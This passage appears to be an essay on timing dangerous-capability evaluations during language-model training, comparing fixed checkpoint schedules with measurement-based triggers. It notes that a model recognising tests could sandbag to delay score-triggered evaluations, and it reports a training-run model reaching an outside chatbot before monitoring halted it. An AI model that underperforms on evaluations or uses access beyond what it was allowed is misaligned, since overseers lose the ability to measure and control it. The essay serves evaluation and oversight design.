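| Changed learning rate | Steps and tokens both match, but the sum of the learning rates doesn't | Widen the interval in the direction of the change |
| Restart | Two checkpoints have the same step number, or the counter jumps | Count the updates behind the surviving weights |
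| New data mixture | Training loss jumps, but loss on a fixed text hardly moves | Run a new pilot or widen the interval |
| Longer context | Sequence length changes in the log, or scores rise only on long prompts | Report short and long prompts separately |
| Noisy test | The capability appears at one checkpoint and is gone at the next | Use more tasks and repeat the test |
| Event after the last checkpoint | Every test is negative | Continue testing until the run ends |

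A changed learning rate is easy to miss because the step and token counts still match the plan. Suppose training becomes unstable at step 10,000 and the team halves the learning rate for the rest of the run. If an event's timing depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, as the grokking delay roughly does, the model at step 20,000 has made only the progress planned for step 15,000. An event forecast for step 20,000 moves to step 30,000.

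Restarts make step numbers ambiguous. After a sudden rise in loss at step 30,000, a team might go back to the checkpoint at step 28,000 and continue with different data. When the counter reaches 30,000 again, the run has made 32,000 updates, but only 30,000 of them contributed to the current weights. The schedule should count only those 30,000. The team should still keep any test results from the abandoned 2,000 steps, because they show what the recipe can produce. If the software restored the weights without Adam's running averages, the first steps after the restart would differ from those in the plan.

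If evaluations are scheduled by training loss, a change in the data mixture can trigger them at the wrong time. Code is often easier to predict than ordinary prose, so increasing its share might lower the training loss from 2.2 to 1.9 within a few steps, before the model has learned anything new. Measuring loss on a fixed text avoids this false trigger, but the forecast could still be wrong because the new data may also change how quickly the capability develops.

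When teams lengthen the context, they often reduce the number of sequences to keep the tokens per step the same, so the change doesn't show up in the step count or the token count. A model whose context grows from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens may suddenly pass a test that includes a long software manual, simply because it can now use the whole manual.

The 19% limit holds only if the test never misses an existing capability. A test that detects one only 80% of the time has a 20% chance of missing it at the first opportunity, which raises the maximum delay to 41%. If the errors are independent, the chance of two misses in a row is 4%, and the maximum delay is then 68%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, nine tests also have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring two positive results in a row cuts this to about 2%, but then even a test that never misses may confirm the capability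 up to 41% late.

If all nine tests between steps 500 and 2,000 are negative, the team knows only that the test didn't find the capability by step 2,000. Continuing to step 143,000 with the same ratio between successive checkpoints would take 25 more checkpoints, while doubling the step number each time would take seven. If the first test is already positive, the team can use earlier saved checkpoints to date the capability's appearance, but it has lost its chance to respond in time.

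### Fixed dates or fixed rules

A team can commit to testing at stated steps or token counts, or whenever a measurement crosses a stated value. A fixed schedule is easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company later had to report that it had finished one round three days late. It now requires an extra analysis when it judges a model to be "significantly more capable", so an outsider would find it much harder to prove that an analysis was late.

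The model's behaviour can't change a fixed schedule either. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly could delay an evaluation triggered by its score, but not one scheduled for step 50,000. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic also acknowledges in its August report that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

Fixed dates can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic found that the three-month interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive ones and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The company said the three-day delay let the teams get better performance from the model and produced better evaluations. A schedule of nine checkpoints could cause the same problem within days, so its tests have to be quick or largely automatic.

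Developers can also manipulate fixed checkpoints if the written plan leaves out the training recipe. A developer that has to test at step 50,000 can quadruple the batch size, so that the model trains on four times as much data before the test, or save its most useful data until after the test. The plan therefore has to include the recipe and require the developer to recalculate the checkpoints when the recipe changes.

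Rules based on measurements work better when training settings change. A rule to test the model when its loss on a fixed text falls below 2.2 needs no conversion for a new batch size or learning rate, although it could miss gains from reinforcement learning. Continuous monitoring can also detect problems between checkpoints. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work wasn't stopped for two and a half hours. A run taking 20 seconds per step would complete 450 steps in that time. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which must still come from a person or an automated system.

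Measurement-based rules cost more to run, and they produce false alarms. They also give influence to whoever chooses the measurement and its threshold. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Outsiders can do this only if the rule states the measurement and threshold exactly. For example, they could enforce "test when the model solves a quarter of these 500 tasks" but not "test when the model becomes significantly more capable."

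It is safest to treat the dates as a minimum and let the rules add tests but never remove them. A manipulated or mistaken measurement can then, at worst, leave the team with its original schedule. The team still has to convert the dates when the recipe changes. In the worked case, it could avoid relying on anyone's recalculation by keeping all six original token counts and all six original step numbers, which means running 12 tests instead of seven. Five extra tests are reasonable if each is automatic and takes an hour. If each test occupies a team of experts for a week, it would make more sense to recalculate and have an outside evaluator approve the new dates.
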